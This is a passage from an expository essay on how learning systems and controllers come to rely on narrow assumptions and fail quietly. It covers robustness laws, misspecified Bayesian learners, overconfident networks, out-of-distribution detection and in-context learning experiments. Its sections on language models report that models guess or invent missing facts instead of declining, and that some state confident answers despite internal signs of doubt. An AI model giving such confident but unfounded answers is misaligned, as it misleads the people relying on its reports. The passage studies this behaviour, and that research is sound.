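Bubeck and Sellke apply their law to MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but the digits vary in far fewer independent ways, with an estimated effective dimension between 15 and 150. A smooth fit would then need about one to nine million parameters, while the old rule of one parameter per data point gives tens of thousands. In another group's 2018 experiments, accuracy on slightly altered digits jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around three million. For ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs, the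 law suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas existing networks trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative because both the effective dimension and the noise are guesses.

Others have since relaxed some of the premises. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, extended such laws to data without isoperimetry. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on parameter size for the most common kinds of two-layer network, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit is necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke built some with enormous parameters that break the law.

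The original law concerns networks that output a number. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for classifiers, which output a category. Stability here is the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier would label differently. A classifier that fits its data with about $n$ parameters must be unstable, and high stability again takes on the order of $nd$ parameters. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, wider networks were more stable. A trade-off can also arise without a limit on parameters. *Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) shows this for models that cannot compare very dissimilar inputs. Because of that limit, these models can generalise better only by telling inputs apart less well.

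These laws support step 1 for one kind of breadth, tolerance of small changes in the input. They also imply that an engineer who shrinks a network far enough must lose either smoothness or some of the close fit to the training data. Bubeck and Sellke prove that the usual trick of training a large network and then a small one to imitate it improves this trade-off by no more than a logarithmic factor. But the engineer can give up the close fit by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. The law then no longer applies, and experiments have confirmed that stopping early helps. So the law limits how small a network can be while keeping both properties, but it does not determine which one a developer under pressure will drop.

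Smoothness also helps little when the bridge closes. One entry in the planner's input changes and the right answer changes completely, so the planner needs to be sensitive to a small difference. Von Berg and colleagues state that their results give no explicit bounds on errors under changed conditions. Still, the law may help explain why a fragile network might pass its tests, because a network can be extremely flat on average but steep in a few places, which a test on randomly chosen inputs could easily miss.

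### Optimal designs that break

Control engineers met a different form of the problem in the 1970s. They had a standard method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, for computing the best controller for a machine such as an aircraft. The controller estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements and acts to minimise a weighted sum of errors and control effort. Bernhardsson and Åström write in *Control System Design* that the method was popular partly because it gives an optimal controller automatically, and that engineers used it in aircraft and the space programme, where good models are often available. If the controller can measure the full state directly, the optimal design stays stable even when the actuator is half as strong as expected, or any amount stronger.

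Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain when the controller has to estimate the state. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control input and one measurement. Let $m$ be the actuator's true strength divided by the strength that the controller assumes. The system can be stable only if

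$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma})},$$

where $q$ is the weight that the designer puts on errors relative to control effort, and $\sigma$ (unrelated to the noise in the law of robustness) is the strength of the disturbances in the design. With both set to 1, an actuator 6 per cent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. With both set to 100, less than 1 per cent is enough, and larger values shrink the margin towards zero. Control engineers often thought of such settings as a way to make a design less sensitive.

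This controller is the best possible one if its model of the machine is exactly right. Doyle proved that optimality alone does not guarantee that it will work if the model is slightly wrong, but he did not prove that every optimal controller is fragile. He told designers to test the margins of each design, and suggested that adding fictitious noise while designing the estimator might restore some robustness but make the controller less than optimal. An unstable controller is hard to overlook, because the errors grow until something breaks or someone intervenes.

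In 1999 Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson described a broader pattern, which they illustrate in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if that square holds a tree, the tree burns along with every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of all squares that still hold a tree afterward. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land adds trees one at a time, always where the next tree will raise the expected yield most. The result is a dense forest divided by firebreaks, with yields above 0.9.

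The firebreaks are closest together where sparks are common. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) shows that in the best arrangement for a continuous version of the model, a patch's area is proportional to the spark probability to the power of −2/3, so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches are 100 times larger. If sparks begin to land evenly across a forest planted for a concentrated pattern, large fires become more likely than small ones. A single missing piece of firebreak also lets a fire spread into the next patch. A randomly planted forest has a lower yield, but its distribution of fire sizes doesn't depend on where sparks land.

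This model comes closest to demonstrating step 2. Firebreaks take up land that could hold trees, so a forester who maximises yield leaves them out wherever sparks have been rare, and the forest then depends on sparks staying rare there. The model's premises are that the forester trusts the map of past sparks and cares only about the average yield. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model doesn't realistically represent any specific system. It also doesn't support step 3, because people always notice a large forest fire.

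Newman and colleagues changed the forester's aim so that large losses count more than in proportion to their size, which makes it worthwhile to break up the largest patches. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion to risk and to 0.888 with strong aversion, and total losses no longer occurred. They conjectured that such forests would also cope better with misplaced sparks and broken firebreaks, because the largest patches are smaller. They warned that robustness could reduce the yield more in other models.

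In this forest, robustness against disaster reduces the yield by less than 2 per cent, and a sensible owner would accept that loss. Whether owners do accept it depends on how selection works. If the spark pattern changes once a century and foresters lose their contracts over one poor harvest, those who add extra firebreaks may be gone before the firebreaks are needed. Newman and colleagues similarly suggest that evolution might simply maximise yield but might also favour robust designs over long periods.

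### What an agent must know to cope with change

The forester's trees could withstand a new pattern of sparks if they stood in small patches everywhere. An agent can also adapt by knowing how its environment works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that adapts well must have this knowledge. They describe an environment as a network of variables, some of which cause others, and a shift as an outside change to one or more of them. An agent's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If its regret is zero under every such shift, an observer can reconstruct the causal network from its decisions alone. If its regret is small, the observer can reconstruct the network approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret.

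The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that, compared with crossing an open bridge, the detour takes 12 minutes longer and driving to a closed bridge takes 50 minutes longer. A good planner switches to the detour when the probability of a closure passes 12/50, or 24 per cent. Now suppose the planner is told that someone will force the bridge shut with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leave things as they are. If the usual closure rate is $r$, the total probability of a closure is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)r$. If the planner switches at $\lambda = 0.2$, we can infer that $r$ is 5 per cent, even though the planner never stated this rate.

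The theorem applies only if the agent does well under shifts to every relevant variable, and only to decisions that don't alter the environment, such as a diagnosis. But the agent is told which shift has occurred, which makes its task easier than in real life. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

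This adds to step 1, because causal knowledge can require data that ordinary training does not contain. However many examples of symptoms and diseases a learner sees, it may be unable to tell which causes which unless it runs experiments or makes further assumptions. A learner that cannot tell must do badly under some shift. But the theorem does not show how much the missing data would cost, or that a developer would decline to buy it. Regret also measures only lost performance, so an agent with high regret might still notice the change and ask for help.

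Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and its rules never change. The agent must handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An observer can then recover the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

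$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

An agent that looks only one step ahead need not contain such a model. For rare events, the bound is loose even for a capable agent. With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most 0.11. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet this standard while treating a bridge closure that happens 1 per cent of the time as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited skill or foresight need only learn the more common transitions. This fits step 2, although the theorem only allows the gap and does not imply that it will occur.

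They also point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a barrier is down whenever a bridge is closed. A planner can plan any trip under the usual rules if it knows only that the two go together. If vandals raise the barrier while the bridge is closed, the planner also has to know that closing the bridge brings the barrier down, and not the other way round. Otherwise it may infer from the raised barrier that the bridge is open and send drivers across without a warning.

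Two extensions relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random and environments that they see only in part, and it requires less generality. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) sets a condition on an agent's average regret over a set of tests instead of requiring it to do well on every goal. An agent with low regret must then track the differences that matter in those tests, but no theorem can guarantee that it tracks differences "that are never tested by the goals".

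The choice of tests therefore matters. If closures make up 1 per cent of the tests, a planner that fails all of those and does perfectly on the rest has an average regret of only 1 per cent. Designers sometimes want a model to leave such things out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a useful model as one that captures selected properties relevant to its purpose. Developers who want the planner to handle closures can include more of them in the tests or penalise each failure on them more heavily. Low regret then requires the planner to keep track of the bridge.

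## Why a system can be confident while its assumption is false

A route planner that doesn't account for closures would do less harm if its stated confidence fell whenever a bridge on its route closed, but it may well stay just as confident. A learner's confidence usually reflects how well one hypothesis fits the evidence compared with the other hypotheses it allows. If all of them are wrong, the least bad one can still end up with nearly all the probability.

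### Two learners and an urn

Suppose a learner draws balls from an urn and puts each one back. It assumes that every urn holds either 90 or 10 per cent red balls, the rest being white, and it starts with even odds. This urn actually holds 60 per cent red. A red ball is nine times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so each red ball multiplies the odds on "90 per cent" by nine. Each white ball divides them by nine. After 60 red balls in 100 draws, the log-odds are

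$$\ln\frac{P(90\%\mid\text{draws})}{P(10\%\mid\text{draws})} = (60-40)\ln 9 \approx 44,$$

which means odds of about 12 quintillion to one. The learner therefore predicts that the next ball will be red with probability 0.90. More data don't help. Another 900 draws at the same rate would raise the log-odds to about 439 and leave the prediction at 0.90.

A second learner starts by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely. After the same 100 draws it predicts red with probability 61/102, or about 0.60.

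Step 1 is true here, but the wider choice adds very little to this second, broad learner's loss. If an urn really is 90 per cent red and yields 90 red balls in 100 draws, the broad learner's total loss is about 2.7 bits more than the narrow learner's. With 60 red balls, the narrow learner loses about 43 bits more than the broad one. The added loss from generality could be much higher in an environment with thousands of interacting conditions, where a learner that allows for everything needs far more data to narrow down the possibilities.

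The statistician R. H. Berk proved the general result in 1966, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains it with a similar two-hypothesis example. The distance from the true distribution $P^*$ to a hypothesis $Q$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P^*\|Q) = \sum_y P^*(y)\,\ln\frac{P^*(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Each observation changes the log-odds of hypothesis $A$ over hypothesis $B$ by the logarithm of the observation's probability under $A$ divided by its probability under $B$. Over many observations, the average change approaches $D(P^*\|B) - D(P^*\|A)$, so the probability moves to whichever hypothesis is closer to the truth. For the 60 per cent urn, "10 per cent" is at a distance of 0.75 and "90 per cent" at 0.31. The log-odds therefore shift towards "90 per cent" by an average of 0.44 per draw, or 44 over 100 draws. The learner would become just as certain if both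 hypotheses were much further from the truth, as long as their distances differed by the same amount.

If the urn held exactly 50 per cent red, the two hypotheses would be equally close. The theorem, as *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states it, then guarantees only that the probability collects on the set of closest hypotheses. The log-odds would wander in steps of ln 9. After 100 draws, there would be a 76 per cent chance that the learner was at least 99.98 per cent sure of one of the two wrong hypotheses.

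Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version of this result for much richer sets of hypotheses. The result holds only under certain conditions, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a case where the probability does not settle even on the closest hypothesis.

### The check that the learner does not make

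The narrow learner's own records contain enough evidence to expose its mistake. If the urn were 90 per cent red, the chance of 60 or fewer red balls in 100 draws would be about $3\times10^{-15}$. Even 20 draws would be enough to raise doubts. If 12 of them were red, the odds on "90 per cent" would already be 6,561 to one, yet that hypothesis gives only about 4 chances in 10,000 of seeing so few red balls. The mistake goes undetected because the updating rule uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods, which can be enormous even when both hypotheses fit the data badly. Detecting it requires looking beyond the assumed set of hypotheses and testing whether the favoured one fits the data.

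*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a check with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast probability of rain should match the fraction of days when it rained. A stricter test requires a match at every level of confidence.

This check takes little effort, but it requires a record of outcomes. A planner's operator who records only that the server delivered a route has nothing to compare with the forecasts. The check also has to cover the right period. Suppose the first 100 draws come from an urn that is 90 per cent red, and later draws come from one that is 10 per cent red. A learner that considers only these two urns and assumes the urn never changes needs about 100 more draws to return to even odds between them. For almost all of that period, it predicts red with a probability of about 0.90, while nine balls in ten are white.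 A check on the latest 20 draws would find about 2 red balls where the learner's forecasts implied 18.

Real AI systems don't usually update probabilities by an exact formula, although transformers can learn to behave much like either of the urn learners. The same kind of misplaced confidence also shows up in measurements of these systems.

### Networks far from their training data

A neural network that sorts images typically computes a score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If there is no category for "none of these", all the probability goes to the categories that exist. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, they proved that as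 almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in some category approaches 100 per cent.

The proof relies mostly on the geometry of ReLU networks, which divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions and are linear (up to a constant) inside each one. An input that keeps growing in the same direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each category's score follows a straight line with a different slope, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit. Softmax turns a large gap into near certainty. Rescaling the confidence afterwards doesn't solve the problem, and neither does rejecting low-confidence inputs, because these inputs have high confidence.

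Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9 per cent confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Normally trained networks still had more than 95 per cent confidence on at least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images. The effect was milder on real photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 95 per cent confidence on CIFAR-10 test images and 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its categories.

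Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 26 per cent, which provides a partial alarm, and the networks made no more errors on the original task. But they could still reach near certainty if the inputs were scaled up further. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) fixes this by adding an extra category that provably absorbs the confidence far from the data. This is roughly like giving the urn learner a third hypothesis, "some other urn".

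Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, so even ordinary changes in the data can make a model's confidence less reliable. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models' self-assessments can likewise be informative in familiar conditions but degrade in unfamiliar ones.

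### Language models that guess

A language model already has the extra option of writing "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They blame the way that developers score models. Nearly all popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right then expects 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from declining. Guessing is never worse under such a rule, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with probability $p$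 of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so guessing at 30 per cent confidence would lose six points on average.

Earlier in training, when a model learns to predict text, its loss is lower if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so training tends to correct systematic overconfidence on text like its training data. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at that stage, and less so after reinforcement learning. This is a problem for the argument that the cost of generality causes quiet failures. If Kalai and colleagues are right, many of these failures come from a scoring rule that rewards guesses, so a developer with an unlimited budget would still get them.

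*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models decline 24 per cent less often on average, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. These models declined less often even on mathematics problems with necessary facts removed, and they often invented the missing facts. A longer instruction describing when to decline helped considerably.

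Some of the questions resemble the closed bridge case because their answers had changed since the models' training data ended. On these questions, models with higher accuracy tended to be worse at declining to answer.

Unlike the narrow urn learner, some language models contain signs of doubt that they leave out of their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, and often answer unsolvable ones anyway. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from a model's internal activity, but the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated confidence to match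 the internal estimate made it much better calibrated. Such failures should be easier to fix than a missing hypothesis, because the model already contains the information that its answer leaves out.

### Calibration in 2026

The newest results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options with 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing. More reasoning effort generally improved scores.

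The test also included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best models' confidence usually dropped to 25 per cent on these, the right level for a pure guess, and the models were if anything underconfident. This is evidence against the claim that language models can't detect when they are guessing.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their average confidence was 88 per cent and their average accuracy was 79 per cent. Difficulty mattered more than this overall average, because the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of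 years. For guesses within one year, the average stated probability was 34 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent according to life tables. Models trained to reason did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.04, against 0.15 for the others.

Michael and colleagues note that people show the same pattern, and that a simple explanation is that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. This matters for step 3 because, if this explanation is right, confidence will fall by less than accuracy when a change in the environment makes a task harder.

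Open mathematical problems are an extreme case of hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its forecasts averaged 62 per cent, but it resolved only nine (10 per cent). The forecasts carried some information, since it resolved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75 per cent or more, but only five of the other 70.

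Selecting problems that looked easy somewhat exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because such a list will include many that the model misjudged. The failures were also visible, because a separate copy of the model checked each claimed solution, a computer verified the final proofs, and the model claimed only partial progress on the 75 problems that stayed open. The model badly overestimated its chances, but no false proof got through, because checking a proof doesn't depend on the prover's confidence.

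Most tasks have no such checker, and on some of them a model's stated confidence can be useless. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong.

Progress on plain factual questions has been rapid. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. The company tracks a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. In spring 2026, the lowest rate in its table was 17 per cent. In the autumn results of *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses revised questions, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent.

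High accuracy does not guarantee a low rate of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in the autumn table, with 68 per cent of answers right, but its net score implies that 22 per cent were wrong, which is about 69 per cent of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, which implies roughly 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. A user who can look up the missing answers elsewhere may well prefer Carbon.

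These tests mostly measure whether a model knows a fact. They rarely change the conditions assumed in training, so they provide only indirect evidence on false assumptions about the environment. They also consist largely of single questions, whereas agents working on long tasks can miss their own errors.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add a separate detector that flags inputs unlike those in training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a common kind, which computes a score for each input, often the network's own confidence, and compares it with a threshold. When Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs passed, 78 per cent of the house numbers also passed for their normally trained CIFAR-10 network. Training against noise cut this to 12 per cent. But with CIFAR-100,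 a similar set of small photographs in other categories, 72 per cent passed before the extra training and 71 per cent after it. These networks date from 2018, so their detection rates don't show how well the best detectors work now, but there is a more basic reason why unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones are hard to catch.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 paper, asked whether any training procedure that sees only familiar examples could produce a good detector for every kind of unfamiliar input. A procedure succeeds if, given enough examples, its error approaches the lowest that its family of detectors allows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are and however common they are. Fang and colleagues proved that no procedure succeeds in general, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

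In the bridge example, requests for routes may look the same whether the bridge is open or closed. If a share $\alpha$ of requests comes on days when it is closed, a detector that flags nothing is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of requests, and one that flags everything is wrong on $1-\alpha$. Which detector is wrong less often depends on $\alpha$, and a record of requests from open days contains no information about $\alpha$.

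Detection can be impossible even if unfamiliar inputs never look like familiar ones. This happens when the number of possible inputs is unlimited and the family of detectors has limited capacity, as families of ordinary neural networks do. With finitely many inputs and a single familiar category, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is possible only if the family contains almost every possible rule for accepting and flagging inputs. Intuitively, this is because the familiar inputs could be any subset of the inputs, and the detector has to accept that subset and flag the rest.

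In the town with 30 streets, a fully general detector, which could learn to accept any subset of the $2^{30}$ combinations of closures, would need one bit of memory for each combination, just as the lookup-table planner needed a table of routes for each.

These theorems cover the worst case, and engineers rarely need a detector for every conceivable environment. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, for example when there are only finitely many kinds of familiar data and one detector can do well on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They think detection can succeed when unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style, and they recommend designing different detectors for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that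 several of the impossibility results become positive under a weaker standard, where the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. The theorems also apply to detectors that use only inputs, whereas a check that compares forecasts with outcomes, like the one for the urn, has information these detectors lack.

### False alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a planner issues 10,000 routes and 100 of them cross a closed bridge. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the bad routes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real. If only 10 routes were bad, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms would be real. The operator would soon start ignoring the alarms, and the real failures would go unnoticed.

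Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more bad routes through. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If investigating an alarm takes two minutes and a missed closure delays a driver by 40 minutes, an alarm is worth investigating when there is more than a 5 per cent chance that it's real. The detector whose alarms are real 15 per cent of the time is therefore useful, unlike the one at 2 per cent.

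### What an alarm has to know

Detecting a false assumption requires allowing for the possibility that it is false. The narrow urn learner needs a wider set of hypotheses, or at least a test of whether the draws look like either urn, because comparing its two hypotheses more carefully cannot show that both are wrong. Detecting that the bridge is closed requires information that differs between open and closed days, and a planner that assumes open streets leaves that information out.

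*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* argues that a trained error detector only moves the problem, since the detector must itself generalise to cases it has never seen. The detector does have to generalise, but noticing an error usually takes less knowledge than avoiding it. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. Under certain conditions, a model's rate of invalid outputs is at least roughly twice the error rate of a simple classifier, built from the same model, that judges whether an output is valid. Similarly, a program that flags any route on which several drivers turn back doesn't need a map, a list of closures or the ability to find a detour.

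Adding an alarm therefore brings back only part of the cost of generality, and how much depends on the alarm. Counting drivers who turn back requires reports of their movements, which cost money to collect. A company that left out closure reports to save money has some reason to leave these out too, and this is the most direct way efficiency pressure could make failures quiet. But the alarm can be much cheaper than a general planner, so the company might reasonably buy the alarm alone.

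The alarm will depend on assumptions too. For example, reports of drivers turning back might arrive over the mobile network, and a flood that closes the bridge could also cut off the nearest phone mast.

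## Training experiments: when a model learns a narrow or a general solution

Researchers test step 2 directly by training many copies of a small model, changing one training condition at a time, and checking whether each copy learns a narrow or a general solution. The clearest experiments use problems simple enough that researchers can calculate exactly what each solution would predict.

### How many tasks a model needs

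In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. The model reads up to 16 examples and predicts each output from the examples before it. Each example pairs eight random inputs, $\mathbf{x}$, with an output, $y$, which is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ plus noise. The model's parameters stay fixed while it reads, so it must work out the task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning.

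During training the models met only $M$ different tasks, though always with fresh examples. If no other task can occur, the best estimate of the hidden list is

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,\mathbf{w}_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $E_i$ is the sum of the squared errors that training task $i$ makes on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the narrow solution. On a new task it gives most of the weight to whichever training tasks fit least badly, much as the two-urn learner did. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that fits $\mathbf{w}$ to the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero. It is optimal when the hidden numbers are random draws from a bell curve, which is how Raventós and colleagues made them.

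With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the narrow solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. Giving the models more examples of each task made them narrower when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, extra examples brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the set of tasks was no more varied.

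This is surprising because the narrow solution always has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the models did worse on their training objective than they could have, and as a result did much better on new tasks. The threshold also grew slowly as the hidden list got longer. With 16 numbers instead of eight, it rose to roughly $2^{15}$ tasks, and with 32 to roughly $2^{16}$, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

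Two of the experiments apply something like efficiency pressure, and both count against step 2. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, lowered the threshold, so the general solution appeared with fewer tasks, though overall performance got worse. Making a small model deeper or wider raised the threshold, so models with more capacity needed more variety before they stopped relying on the tasks they had seen.

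Saving money on data has the opposite effect. A developer who trains on 1,000 tasks because 30,000 would be too expensive gets a narrow model, and Raventós and colleagues found that buying more examples of the same 1,000 tasks makes the model worse at new tasks. So whether efficiency pressure produces narrow assumptions depends on what the developer is trying to save.

### How different the tasks have to be

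A large number of tasks doesn't help much if they all resemble one another. A route planner trained on four hundred towns without a river would learn nothing about bridges. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how different the tasks were separately from how many there were. Each task is again a list of numbers, usually ten, scaled so that it corresponds to a point on a sphere. They took the training tasks from a cap around one pole and tested the models on tasks from the whole sphere, including some almost directly opposite that pole.

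Models trained on a cap that reached less than about 120 degrees from the pole did well inside it and badly outside it. Once the cap reached 120 degrees, they did about equally well over the whole sphere, including the part they had never seen. The threshold rose to about 135 degrees when the outputs were noisy. The threshold stayed at about 120 degrees when Goddard and colleagues used networks with two, three or ten layers, or tasks with as few as three numbers.

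This result is less impressive than the angles make it seem, because the models needed to see most of the possible tasks. A 120-degree cap covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94 per cent of a sphere in ten dimensions. Still, a perfect Bayesian learner with the same assumption could not do as well, because if it is certain that every task lies inside the cap, it can never infer one outside it, however many examples it reads.

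Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models with different combinations of cap size and number of tasks. Models trained on too few tasks did well only on those tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a small cap could solve new tasks inside the cap but not beyond it. Models learned the general solution only when they were trained on many tasks from a large cap. Other groups have found that transformers fail under some other changes, such as when the new tasks are at right angles to all the training tasks.

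The narrow models did have an advantage on tasks like those in training. When the prompt contained only a few examples, models trained on small caps beat ordinary least squares, the usual general method. Training had already narrowed the range of likely answers, while least squares had only the examples to work from. This supports step 1, but generality here requires more evidence about each new task rather than a larger model.

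### The trade-off between loss and complexity

The narrow solution predicts the training tasks better, but it has to store all of them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this into an equation for which solution a model will use. They treat training as if it updated the odds between the two, starting from a preference for the simpler one. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the narrow solution is

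$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

The term with $\Delta L$ measures the evidence from the data. $\Delta L(D)$ is how much lower the narrow solution's average loss is than the general solution's on the training tasks. This difference shrinks as $D$ grows, because a dense enough collection of tasks is much like the full range. The evidence grows with training, but more slowly than the number of steps. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much more slowly. It comes from the power law by which a network's loss falls during training. The constant $\gamma$ sets the scale.

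The subtracted term penalises complexity. It stands for $\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the Kolmogorov complexities of the narrow (memorising) and general solutions. No program can calculate these exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing the code and data that each solution requires. Unlike $K_G$, $K_M$ grows with the number of tasks, because the narrow solution has to store every one. The exponent $\beta$ describes how strongly the network is biased against complex solutions.

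The model's prediction is then a weighted average of the two solutions' predictions, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the narrow one. Suppose the complexity term is 20, the evidence term has reached 10, and $\alpha$ is one half. Then $\eta = -10$ and the narrow solution has a weight of about 0.00005. After four times as much training, the evidence term has doubled to 20 and the two solutions have equal weight. After nine times as much, the evidence term is 30 and the narrow solution has a weight of about 0.99995.

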